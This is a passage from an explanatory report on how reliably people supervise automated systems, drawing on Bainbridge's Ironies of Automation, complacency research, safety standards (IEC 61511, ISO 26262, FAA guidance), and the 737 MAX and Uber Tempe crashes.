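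Simulation lets developers avoid driving the distances that the 3/n rule requires. They can simulate 300 million miles without waiting 17 months, and repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. But the rule then puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the real rate may be higher. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, which researchers checked against 20 requirements. Tests on a physical model showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

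Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving that none remain, and to find them, someone has to choose the right conditions to simulate. The Ariane 5 inquiry concluded that engineers could have discovered the fault on the ground by testing the navigation system with the new rocket's expected flight path, but they had left that flight path out of the system's requirements and tests.

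## What automation does to the people who supervise it

Testing never finds every fault in a machine, so designers often have a person watch it and step in when it fails. An analyst then needs a failure probability for that person. The figure for someone who does the same job by hand is likely to be too low, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, but much of its argument applies to any machine with a human supervisor.

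Automation removes the easy parts of a job, as on the vessel that Cook and colleagues describe. The operators keep the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

Companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operators, then ask those operators to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, an automatic valve can keep refilling it, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open. By the time the operator sees the level fall, there may be little time left to respond.

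### Attention

According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert them to problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

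Drivers have the same difficulty. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people who had to watch for hazards noticed fewer of them as time went on. They also found the work demanding and stressful, although the car was doing the driving.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of a related problem, complacency, which means relying on a machine so much that one checks it too little. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes,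 people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

The complacency disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor. They then detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. Complacency in this experiment depended on other work competing for attention, so an analyst could easily miss it by testing people who have only the machine to supervise. Test drivers told to watch for failures in a simulator, for example, may do much better than the same drivers on their way home from work.

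### Skill and context

Experienced plant operators change a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators who have only watched the automation for years may perform like beginners again. If the plant then starts to swing, they have to work out whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

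People who supervise an automated plant may forget how it works, because knowledge they rarely use is hard to recall. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. If that is right, records from an automated system's first years can make supervision look more reliable than it will be once those supervisors retire.

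Bainbridge argues that skill declines without practice but does not measure how fast. Her point about smooth control rests on experiments that compared experienced operators with beginners, rather than the same operators before and after years of automation. An analyst can reasonably treat lack of practice as a performance-shaping factor, but cannot estimate the size of its effect from this work.

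People need time to understand a situation before they take control. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver whose car suddenly hands back control at 120 km/h travels 33 metres in every second spent working out what is happening. A remote agent who connects to a stranded robotaxi also has not seen what led up to the problem. Both can act at once, but only on very little information.

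Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures develop more slowly, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator some time to think. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators hardly ever practise on the job.

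### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Machines can help with each stage of a task, from gathering information and interpreting it to choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when the machine reaches later stages and the person has less say at each one. Some psychologists expect more automation to improve everyday performance but make things worse when the machine fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

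The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom wrote it with another colleague, summarise its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but they were also less aware of what was going on, and they performed worse when it failed.

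The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to resume the task by hand. Only nine experiments measured such takeovers, and five of them found that more automation made performance worse. The correlation was −0.90 where experimenters compared machines that only interpreted information with machines that also chose what to do, but this figure appears to rest on just two experiments. Because the method uses rankings, it doesn't show how many more hazards people missed, so an analyst cannot turn any of these numbers into a human error probability.

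Earlier studies, in which most participants were students doing simple tasks, found that people became less aware of the situation as the degree of automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear crews, who followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room. The crews became more aware of the situation as automation increased. Automation had no measurable effect on their workload or on how well they handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

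Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, the automation was a computer system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief equipment. It kept working during the "failures", in which a valve failed to close. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

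They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what those readings currently showed. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance. The crews said they felt further removed from the process as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues agree that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether its findings apply there.

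In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further and argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind. On this view, more laboratory experiments would not help much, because researchers have to learn about complex systems by studying those systems.

Designers of partly automated cars still have reason to take the meta-analysis seriously. When such a car reaches its limits, the automation stops driving and the driver has to take over, much as in the takeover experiments. Ordinary drivers are also more like students who have just learned a task than like a licensed crew that trains regularly. The nuclear experiment is a better guide to software that helps professionals and keeps working while they deal with a fault elsewhere.

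### Checking a machine's answers

Many people now supervise software by checking its answers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice when it is wrong. An accounting system at the UK Post Office, which did not use AI, contributed to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those responsible accepted the system's errors as correct, even though this meant believing that hundreds of branch managers were thieves.

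To check a machine's answers sensibly, a person needs a good idea of how often it is wrong. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examined data from experiments in which 260 students classified ships with automated advice. The students chose a classification, saw the machine's recommendation and could accept or reject it. After learning the correct answer, they estimated the chance that the machine would be right next time. The experimenters changed the machine's reliability without warning. In one condition, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%.

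On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true value, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest result had a large effect on the next estimate. One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, describes this kind of adjustment:

**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)**

The latest result counts as 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone expects the machine to be right 90% of the time when its true reliability drops to 30%. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, that person would still expect it to be right about 51% of the time after ten ships and 37% after 20. In the meantime, they would accept too much bad advice.

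The students found out the correct answer every time, which supervisors at work often don't. A supervisor who approves a wrong answer may hear about it months later or never, and so may take even longer than the students did to notice that a software update has made the machine worse. But the students had little to lose, so professionals might check more carefully.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. An analyst who credits both the operator and the aid would overestimate how well such a system performs, even though the operators were not complacent.

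### Drivers with other things to do

Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal American crash involving the system in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", and added that this was not a recommended use. Kahn and colleagues describe this episode and NHTSA's later findings. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

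A list of crashes doesn't show how often drivers misuse automation, and experiments haven't settled the question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when automation was on, but others did not. The earlier evidence it describes on mental workload was also mixed.

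Answering emails at the wheel is goal-oriented behaviour in the terms that Sträter uses. For such behaviour, he replaces the ASEP values with those of CAHR, short for Connectionism Assessment of Human Reliability, which gives probabilities for four ways in which people resolve a conflict between their own view or aims and the situation:

| Behaviour | What the person does | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
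| **Habit** | Ignores contrary signs because "we've always done it this way" | 0.17 |
| **Eagerness to act** | Tries to satisfy every goal at once and acts faster than necessary | 0.15 |
| **Reluctance to act** | Hesitates, for fear of serious consequences or blame | 0.10 |
| **Fixation** | Is deeply convinced of being right | 0.22 |

Sträter thinks that designers focus on the attentive driver in good weather and respond to problems by widening the range of conditions the car is designed to handle. The driver then has to intervene less often, so he turns to other things. When conditions eventually exceed the range, the driver is less able to help, and the accident is more serious. Sträter calls this the paradox of automation. He lists accidents that he thinks fit the pattern, from Three Mile Island to the Uber crash in Tempe, but does not measure whether drivers' attention falls as the range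 widens.

*Gestaltung menschlicher zuverlässigkeit beim autonomen autofahren* (2019), a paper from a VDI conference, proposes that driver and machine should steer in parallel, with equal authority, instead of leaving the driver to supervise. This would keep the driver in practice, but according to the paper, the full benefit would come only after about 30 years, and only if the law requires the equipment and drivers cannot turn it off.

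### When supervision helps

A small calculation shows how much depends on the supervisor. The machine and driver figures are illustrative. Suppose a driver without automation misses one hazard in 1,000, and a machine misses one in 100. If a driver who supervises the machine is as attentive as before, and misses hazards independently of the machine, both miss a hazard with this probability:

**0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001**

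This is a hundred times better than the driver alone. If the driver is distracted, and the CAHR value for habit is a fair substitute for the effect of a phone, the result is:

**0.01 × 0.17 = 0.0017**

The car now misses more hazards than it would if the person simply drove it, although the machine has not changed. In general, adding the machine helps only if:

**P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given machine misses) < P(driver alone misses)**

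Dividing both sides by the machine's probability gives the break-even point for the supervisor:

**P(person misses, given machine misses) < P(driver alone misses) ÷ P(machine misses)**

In the example, this is 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1. A driver supervising the machine has to catch more than nine in ten of the hazards it misses to do better than driving without it.

Even an attentive supervisor can fail to reach that level, because hazards that are hard for the machine to see may also be hard for the person to see. If an analyst borrowed the dependence formulas from THERP, "low" dependence would raise the attentive supervisor's failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.05, making the combined system only about twice as good as the driver alone. "Moderate" dependence would raise it to about 0.14, which is already above the break-even point.

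The same method can quantify Sträter's four combinations of driver behaviour and driving conditions. This example assumes that the machine misses half of all hazards when operating outside its design range and, for simplicity, that bad weather does not affect the person.

| Chance that a hazard gets past both | Within the design range (machine misses 1 in 100) | Beyond it (machine misses 1 in 2) |
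|---|---|---|
| **Attentive supervisor (0.001)** | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| **Distracted supervisor (0.17)** | 0.0017 | 0.085 |
| **Driver alone** | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Real drivers switch between the states described in the two rows. Within the design range, the combination beats the driver alone on average as long as the supervisor is distracted for less than about 59% of hazards. Beyond the range, the break-even point falls to 0.002, and the supervisor can be distracted for only about one hazard in 170. An analysis that covers only good conditions would therefore make a great deal of phone use look acceptable when it would be very dangerous in fog.

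But the comparison unfairly favors manual drivers, because it ignores that people also use phones when they drive by hand. Suppose manual drivers are distracted during 5% of hazards and miss 17% of those. Their overall probability of missing a hazard rises from 0.001 to about 0.0095. Within the design range, even a permanently distracted supervisor with a machine would do better, at 0.0017. An analyst who compares distracted supervisors with perfectly attentive manual drivers makes the automation look worse than it is. To find out which comparison is closer to reality, researchers need to measure how much distraction automation adds, which the driving studies disagree about.

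Improving the machine raises the break-even point, so the supervisor can miss more hazards before the combination does worse than the driver alone. Once the machine misses no more hazards than the driver would alone, even a bad supervisor cannot make the combination worse than the driver, provided that the supervisor never interferes with correct actions and the machine creates no new hazards. Until then, an improvement can make the combination worse, which happens whenever it raises the supervisor's probability of missing a hazard by a larger factor than it lowers the machine's. For example, if an attentive person supervises a machine that misses one hazard in ten, the combination misses one in 10,000. If the same person starts looking at a phone because the machine is ten times better, the combination misses 17 in 10,000.

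### How well founded are the CAHR values?

Sträter developed CAHR for nuclear plants and, unlike many methods, it has a basis in real work. *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience* (Sträter, 2000), a translation of a dissertation finished in 1995, describes his analysis of 165 recorded events that involved human error. He identified 30 factors that influence reliability and used a network model to relate errors to the conditions in which they occurred.

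Event records leave out most successes, so Sträter needed a statistical model to estimate probabilities from them. He compared his estimates with 79 values from THERP and found good agreement overall, but also some deviations that matter for safety analyses. This agreement only modestly supports his estimates, because much of THERP rests on expert judgement.

He gives no derivation for the four values in his talk, and none of them applies to someone using a phone. A driver who is reading a message has stopped looking at the road, whereas a nuclear operator fixed on the wrong diagnosis may still be studying the displays closely. The driver's chance of missing a hazard depends mainly on how long they look away and how quickly the hazard develops. It could be well below 0.17 for a short glance and close to 1 if a child runs into the street during a long one.

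Other methods use values of similar size for wrong decisions, but the evidence for them is no stronger. Reer (2007), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, found that such probabilities mostly came from the judgement of a method's developers or users, often without a documented derivation. CREAM, one of the methods he reviewed, has a base value of 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis but only 0.01 for a decision error, with no explanation for the 20-fold difference. Reer also lists an empirically based value, a 0.2 probability that a crew would wrongly shut off a relief valve, which French analysts estimated from simulator exercises. This estimate is for a trained crew in a particular emergency, so it too reveals little about drivers.

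The values are plausible as rough orders of magnitude, but the example's conclusion depends on more precise ones. With a machine that misses one hazard in 100, the break-even point is 0.1. The value for reluctance is exactly 0.1, and the other three are higher. If the true probabilities were half as high, all except fixation would fall below the break-even point, and the loss of safety that Sträter finds would become a gain.

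## How standards credit people and machines

Industries need to assess safety before researchers agree on how often a distracted driver misses a hazard, so their standards settle part of the question by rule. Some rules limit the risk reduction that an analysis may claim for a person or a device, and others define what the analyst may assume about them. The rules differ greatly between chemical plants, cars and aircraft.

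### An operator's response to an alarm

Refineries and chemical plants use IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems, such as a device that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Many companies decide how reliable the device has to be using layer-of-protection analysis, an optional method. IEC (2016) describes it in an informative annex. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation arises, multiplies this by the failure probability of each independent layer of protection, and compares the result with a target.

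Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years and the company will tolerate a burst tank once in 10,000 years. The layers together have to cut the risk a thousandfold. If an operator who responds to an alarm cuts it tenfold, the automatic device has to cut it another hundredfold.

Ten is also the usual limit for the operator. Guidance published with the first edition of IEC 61511 allows a claim of up to ten for a response to an alarm. Anyone who wants to claim more has to build the whole chain to the standard, from the sensor and the alarm display to the operator's response and the valve. Automatic safety functions that meet the standard fall into four safety integrity levels, and the comparison looks like this:

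**Operator's response to an alarm: up to 10. Certified automatic function: from 10 at the lowest level to 100,000 at the highest.**

The guidance is cautious about operators because they may have to act quickly and the task may be complex. Even a claim of tenfold risk reduction requires a written description of the response, enough time to carry it out, and trained operators. The alarm also needs its own sensor, because a fault in a sensor shared with the control system could both cause the dangerous pressure and keep the alarm from sounding.

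Much the same limit applies to the computer that normally runs the plant as to people. Unless the company builds the computer to the standard, it can only claim that the computer reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. Credit for certified equipment is also limited. In one example, a system cuts a risk about 3,300-fold. The guidance does not allow an analyst to assume that two such systems would cut it ten-million-fold, because a shared design, a maintenance error or a frozen air line could disable both.

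The failure probability allowed for an operator's response to an alarm also covers equipment failures. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper for chemical engineers, calculates that the hardware of an alarm in an ordinary control system contributes a failure probability of 0.045, so even an operator who never made a mistake could reduce the risk only 22-fold. A tenfold reduction requires a total failure probability of no more than 0.1, which lets the operator fail just under 6% of the time. With certified hardware, which contributes 0.024, the operator may fail just under 8% of the time. An analyst who treats the factor of ten as a measure of human reliability therefore attributes faults in sensors and valves to the operator.

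A single limit also can't fit every task. The reactor crew that had to start feed and bleed had an estimated failure probability of 0.0046, or a 220-fold risk reduction, so a limit of ten would understate the reduction by a factor of more than 20. But on the task that half the crews in the Halden simulator failed, the crews cut the risk only twofold, so a claim of ten would have overstated the reduction by a factor of five.

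Layer-of-protection analysis has no layer for operators who notice rising pressure and correct it before any alarm sounds. If the estimate that pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years comes from the plant's records, it already reflects their work. If removing the operators made the pressure dangerous once a year instead, the risk would rise tenfold, even without counting the alarms that nobody would answer.

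### One steering fault, rated twice

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three scales and give people no numerical credit. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure runs from E1 to E4, where E4 means the car spends more than a tenth of its operating time in situations where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is the judged ability of the driver or others to avoid harm. At C1, at least 99% of them can avoid it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

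The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D. The standard assigns the level using a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For sums below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a steering assistant suddenly pulls a car towards the oncoming lane of a main road. Here are two possible ratings of the same fault:

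| Assumed driver | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holds the wheel and corrects at once** | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| **Reads a message** | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

The target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours of operation at level D and less than one per ten million hours at level B, where it is only a recommendation. Level D also requires stricter methods of development and testing. A manufacturer that assumes the first driver can therefore fit less reliable steering electronics.

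Under the standard, engineers should assume a driver like the first, who is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys the law, although they should also consider foreseeable misuse. This driver is close to the attentive one that Sträter thinks designers focus on too much. If his value of 0.17 for habit applied here, only 83% of drivers would correct the steering, and the rating would be C3.

Engineers can test controllability with real drivers, but the 3/n rule applies to these tests too. If all the drivers succeed in a 20-driver test, the size mentioned in the standard's annex, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. That is below even the 90% needed for C2. Showing the 99% needed for C1 would take about 300 drivers with no failures, so in practice C1 depends most on judgement, although it relaxes the requirements most.

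If there is no driver, nobody in the car can correct the steering. Other road users may still get out of the way, but a cautious engineer would choose C3, and the required level would be D. A remote operator wouldn't change that, because the car would cross the line before the operator understood the fault. In this respect the standard works as it should, since a company that removes the driver has to build better equipment.

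However, ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, applies when a camera works as designed but the software still mistakes a person for a shadow. The three scales also give drivers no credit for slowing down before a tight curve. Engineers can see from the rating that they must replace the driver's corrections of faults, but they need other sources to learn what else the driver was doing.

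### What aircraft makers may assume about pilots

In aviation, crew action has long counted as part of a safe design. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the guidance that Boeing followed for the 737 MAX, lists 11 techniques for making an aircraft tolerate failures, including backup systems, physical separation, and procedures for the crew to follow after a failure. Under this guidance, one technique alone is seldom enough, and the pilot must be able to continue to a safe landing without exceptional skill or strength.

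Aircraft manufacturers account for the pilots' response when they rate each hazard. By the usual targets, a "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. If a failure would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots respond, and the manufacturer rates it as major because it expects them to respond, the manufacturer is in effect crediting the pilots with a 10,000-fold risk reduction. A chemical plant may normally claim only a tenfold reduction for its operators' response.

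The comparison is a little unfair, because airline pilots train for emergencies and manufacturers test many failures with pilots in a simulator. But if the failure happens once in 100,000 hours, the pilots can fail to cope with it no more than once in 10,000 times, although the analysis does not state that figure. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30,000 simulator trials in which the pilots coped every time to demonstrate that reliability.

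### What the 737 MAX crews faced

The 1988 guidance says that no single failure should prevent a safe landing, whatever its probability. In the aircraft as Boeing first delivered it, a false reading from one sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as major and counted on the pilots to stop it, so it did not treat the false reading as a threat to the aircraft in its analysis.

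Boeing told the NTSB that the rating rested on four assumptions: pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, they would not need exceptional skill, they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column, and they would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they agreed with the FAA's rules and guidance.

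The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 met some of these expectations. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and each time the pilots used the trim switches to bring it back up, though not fully at the end. MCAS started again five seconds after each correction. The pilots never used the two switches that would have stopped it permanently.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the flight data suggest that the crew used those switches. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the switches were apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's analysis treated the pilots' response as something that either happens or doesn't, but both crews carried out part of it, amid warnings that the simulator tests had left out.

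In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. In the first two, it asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then every other maker of large airliners, reconsider each assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to unwanted control movements. The makers should consider all the alerts that pilots might face at once, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The third recommendation was to inform regulators abroad. The fourth and fifth were to establish proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and rules that require those methods. The last two concerned displays that show a crew which problem to deal with first.

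The NTSB quotes a joint study by the FAA and industry that had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. Manufacturers still had to assume something about pilots, and the guidance let them assume that pilots would succeed.

### What the FAA has changed

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule issued in August 2024, deals mainly with hidden failures, which nobody notices until a second failure makes them dangerous. It also requires the aircraft to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Boeing was among those who asked the FAA to add the wording about timing. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, all made between 1999 and 2014, but none of the seven from 2019.

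The guidance that accompanies the rule, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, is more relevant to MCAS. A manufacturer may still rate a failure as less severe because the crew can deal with it, but may not use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design". The manufacturer has to check that pilots can detect the failure and have the time and physical ability to respond, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. An analyst who followed this guidance for MCAS would have had to consider what happens if the crew never turns off the trim.

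It is harder to establish how pilots will behave. GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, convened human-factors specialists from its industry to review the reports on the MAX. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews. It proposed that industry create a method that would use a representative range of pilots and test failures in combination as well as alone. This would correct the main fault in Boeing's tests, although manufacturers would then be designing the tests of their own assumptions. A second GAMA report, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), went to regulators that December.

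Congress had also ordered an expert review of these assumptions, including how quickly pilots respond when several warnings conflict. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a public summary last updated in March 2025, says the agency is expanding its evaluation of what manufacturers assume about response times. It mentions no new standard response time or mandatory test. It isn't clear how far this work had come by 2026.

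### One safety driver in Tempe

When Uber tested automated cars in Arizona, no standard limited how far it could rely on the person in the driver's seat. The state did not require an application for tests with someone on board, and safety reports to NHTSA were voluntary, so Uber did not have to justify that reliance to state or federal regulators.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as one of Uber's cars approached at about 45 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

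| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| **About 6** | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| **5.6** | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| **5.2 to 1.5** | Keeps changing the classification | Is looking down |
| **1.2** | Recognises an emergency, but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
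| **0.2** | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently | Is looking at the road |
| **0.02** | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions and could no longer predict where she was going. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company's training for safety drivers included jaywalkers.

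Uber had built in the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The safety driver was supposed to take over during the pause if the danger was real, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun. When the alert came, the car was about 12 feet from the woman, too close for any driver to act on it. The plan therefore worked only if the driver had already noticed the danger without help.

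After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. If the car had braked as hard as the software allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had worked instantly, it would have hit the woman at a little under 20 mph instead of 39. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

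The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Relying on a person could therefore have worked, but this driver was streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, still used two. The second person could also watch the road and, the NTSB adds, served as a reminder to the driver of her duties. A driver would be very unlikely to watch a show for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat.

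Uber also had evidence that its assumption about drivers was weak. Cameras filmed the drivers, and supervisors seldom watched the recordings but still caught 18 people breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained half of them and dismissed the rest.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put the second person back in the car, installed a camera that reacts when the driver looks away, reactivated Volvo's emergency brake and removed the one-second pause.

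### Credit for the last moment

Boeing and Uber both expected people to do a great deal in an emergency, but the rules did not require either company to consider what those people did the rest of the time. A hazard rating credits pilots with countering a runaway trim motor, but not with slowing down early or flying around a storm. ISO 26262 likewise credits drivers with correcting a steering fault, but not with leaving a longer gap in the rain.

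This is because an analyst can link a rescue to a particular failure and include it in the fault tree, whereas routine caution works before there is any failure. A company can therefore conclude that it hardly needs people in normal operation and give them less to do, while still depending on them when the machine fails. With less to do, they lose attention and practice, as Bainbridge described.

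Investigators examined the two cases because people had died, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often. Chemical plants, where the credit given to operators has a low limit, tend towards the opposite error.

The conditions that plants attach to that limit would have helped in both cases. An alert 0.2 seconds before a collision leaves no time to respond, so Uber could have claimed no credit for it. On the 737 MAX, the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off misleading warnings, and an analyst required to show that the alarms were independent of the original fault would have found this connection.

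### The case for a limit

The best argument for a fixed limit is that human performance varies and is hard to verify. A valve of a given type behaves much the same at every plant, but an operator's response depends on who is on shift, how many other alarms are sounding and when the operator last trained. To show that operators miss no more than one alarm in 100, a company would need about 300 responses without a failure. If an alarm sounds once a year, collecting them would take 300 years, and drills are a poor substitute when operators expect them.

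The 3/n rule is equally strict for a single safety device, but the device's manufacturer can combine failure data from thousands of identical parts, and technicians can test it at regular intervals. Analysts of human reliability have no comparable data or tests, and in the Halden experiment they disagreed widely about the same crews. The limit of ten prevents an optimistic analyst from persuading a company to leave out a safety device that it needs.

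However, the limit discourages companies from investing in their operators. Suppose a company improves its displays and training until operators miss one alarm in 50 instead of one in 20. The analysis doesn't change, because the operators get credit for a factor of ten in both cases. If the company spends the same money on a better automatic device, it can claim the whole improvement. Over many such decisions, money goes to equipment even where spending it on operators would have reduced risk more.

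## Human performance as the standard a machine must meet

An authority can measure how well people do a task and require the machine to do it at least as well, instead of limiting how much credit a safety analysis gives people and machines. Analysts then don't have to estimate how reliably someone will supervise the machine, because they compare the machine with people who do the job themselves. But someone has to choose which people to measure, at which task and in what conditions, and this choice can determine whether a machine passes.

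### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that take over the driving on a motorway for part of a trip. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), the regulation originally limited these systems to speeds below 60 km/h and did not allow lane changes.

Even a perfect system would hit a car that cuts in too close, so the regulation needs a way to tell which collisions a system should avoid. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it uses the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver". If this driver would avoid a collision, the system has to avoid it too. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the simulated driver has these values:

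| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| **Notices the other car** | When it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| **Judges the risk** | 0.4 seconds |
| **Starts to brake** | 0.75 seconds later |
| **Reaches full braking** | Another 0.6 seconds later |
| **Full braking** | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car at 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap between them shrinks by 5.56 metres every second. Before the simulated driver has matched the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by:

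- **Before braking:** 5.56 × 1.15 = 6.4 metres
- **While the braking builds up:** 2.9 metres, as the difference in speed falls to 3.28 metres per second
- **At full braking:** 3.28² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 0.7 metres

The driver therefore needs a gap of about ten metres when they notice the other car. The system has to avoid the collision if the gap is 12 metres, but the collision counts as unpreventable if the gap is eight. A driver who first looked at a phone for two seconds would need 21 metres. A machine that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about five metres, half what the standard's driver needs.

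A careful driver might have avoided this situation altogether. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) points out that the regulation's scenario starts when the lane change begins, and starts its scenarios a few seconds earlier. In those seconds, a driver may see that the car in the next lane is catching up with a slow lorry and is likely to move over soon. If she eases off for three seconds at a gentle 1 m/s², she slows to 49 km/h and gains 4.5 metres. At that speed, she needs a gap of only four metres, so she avoids even the collisions that the regulation treats as unpreventable at the original speeds.

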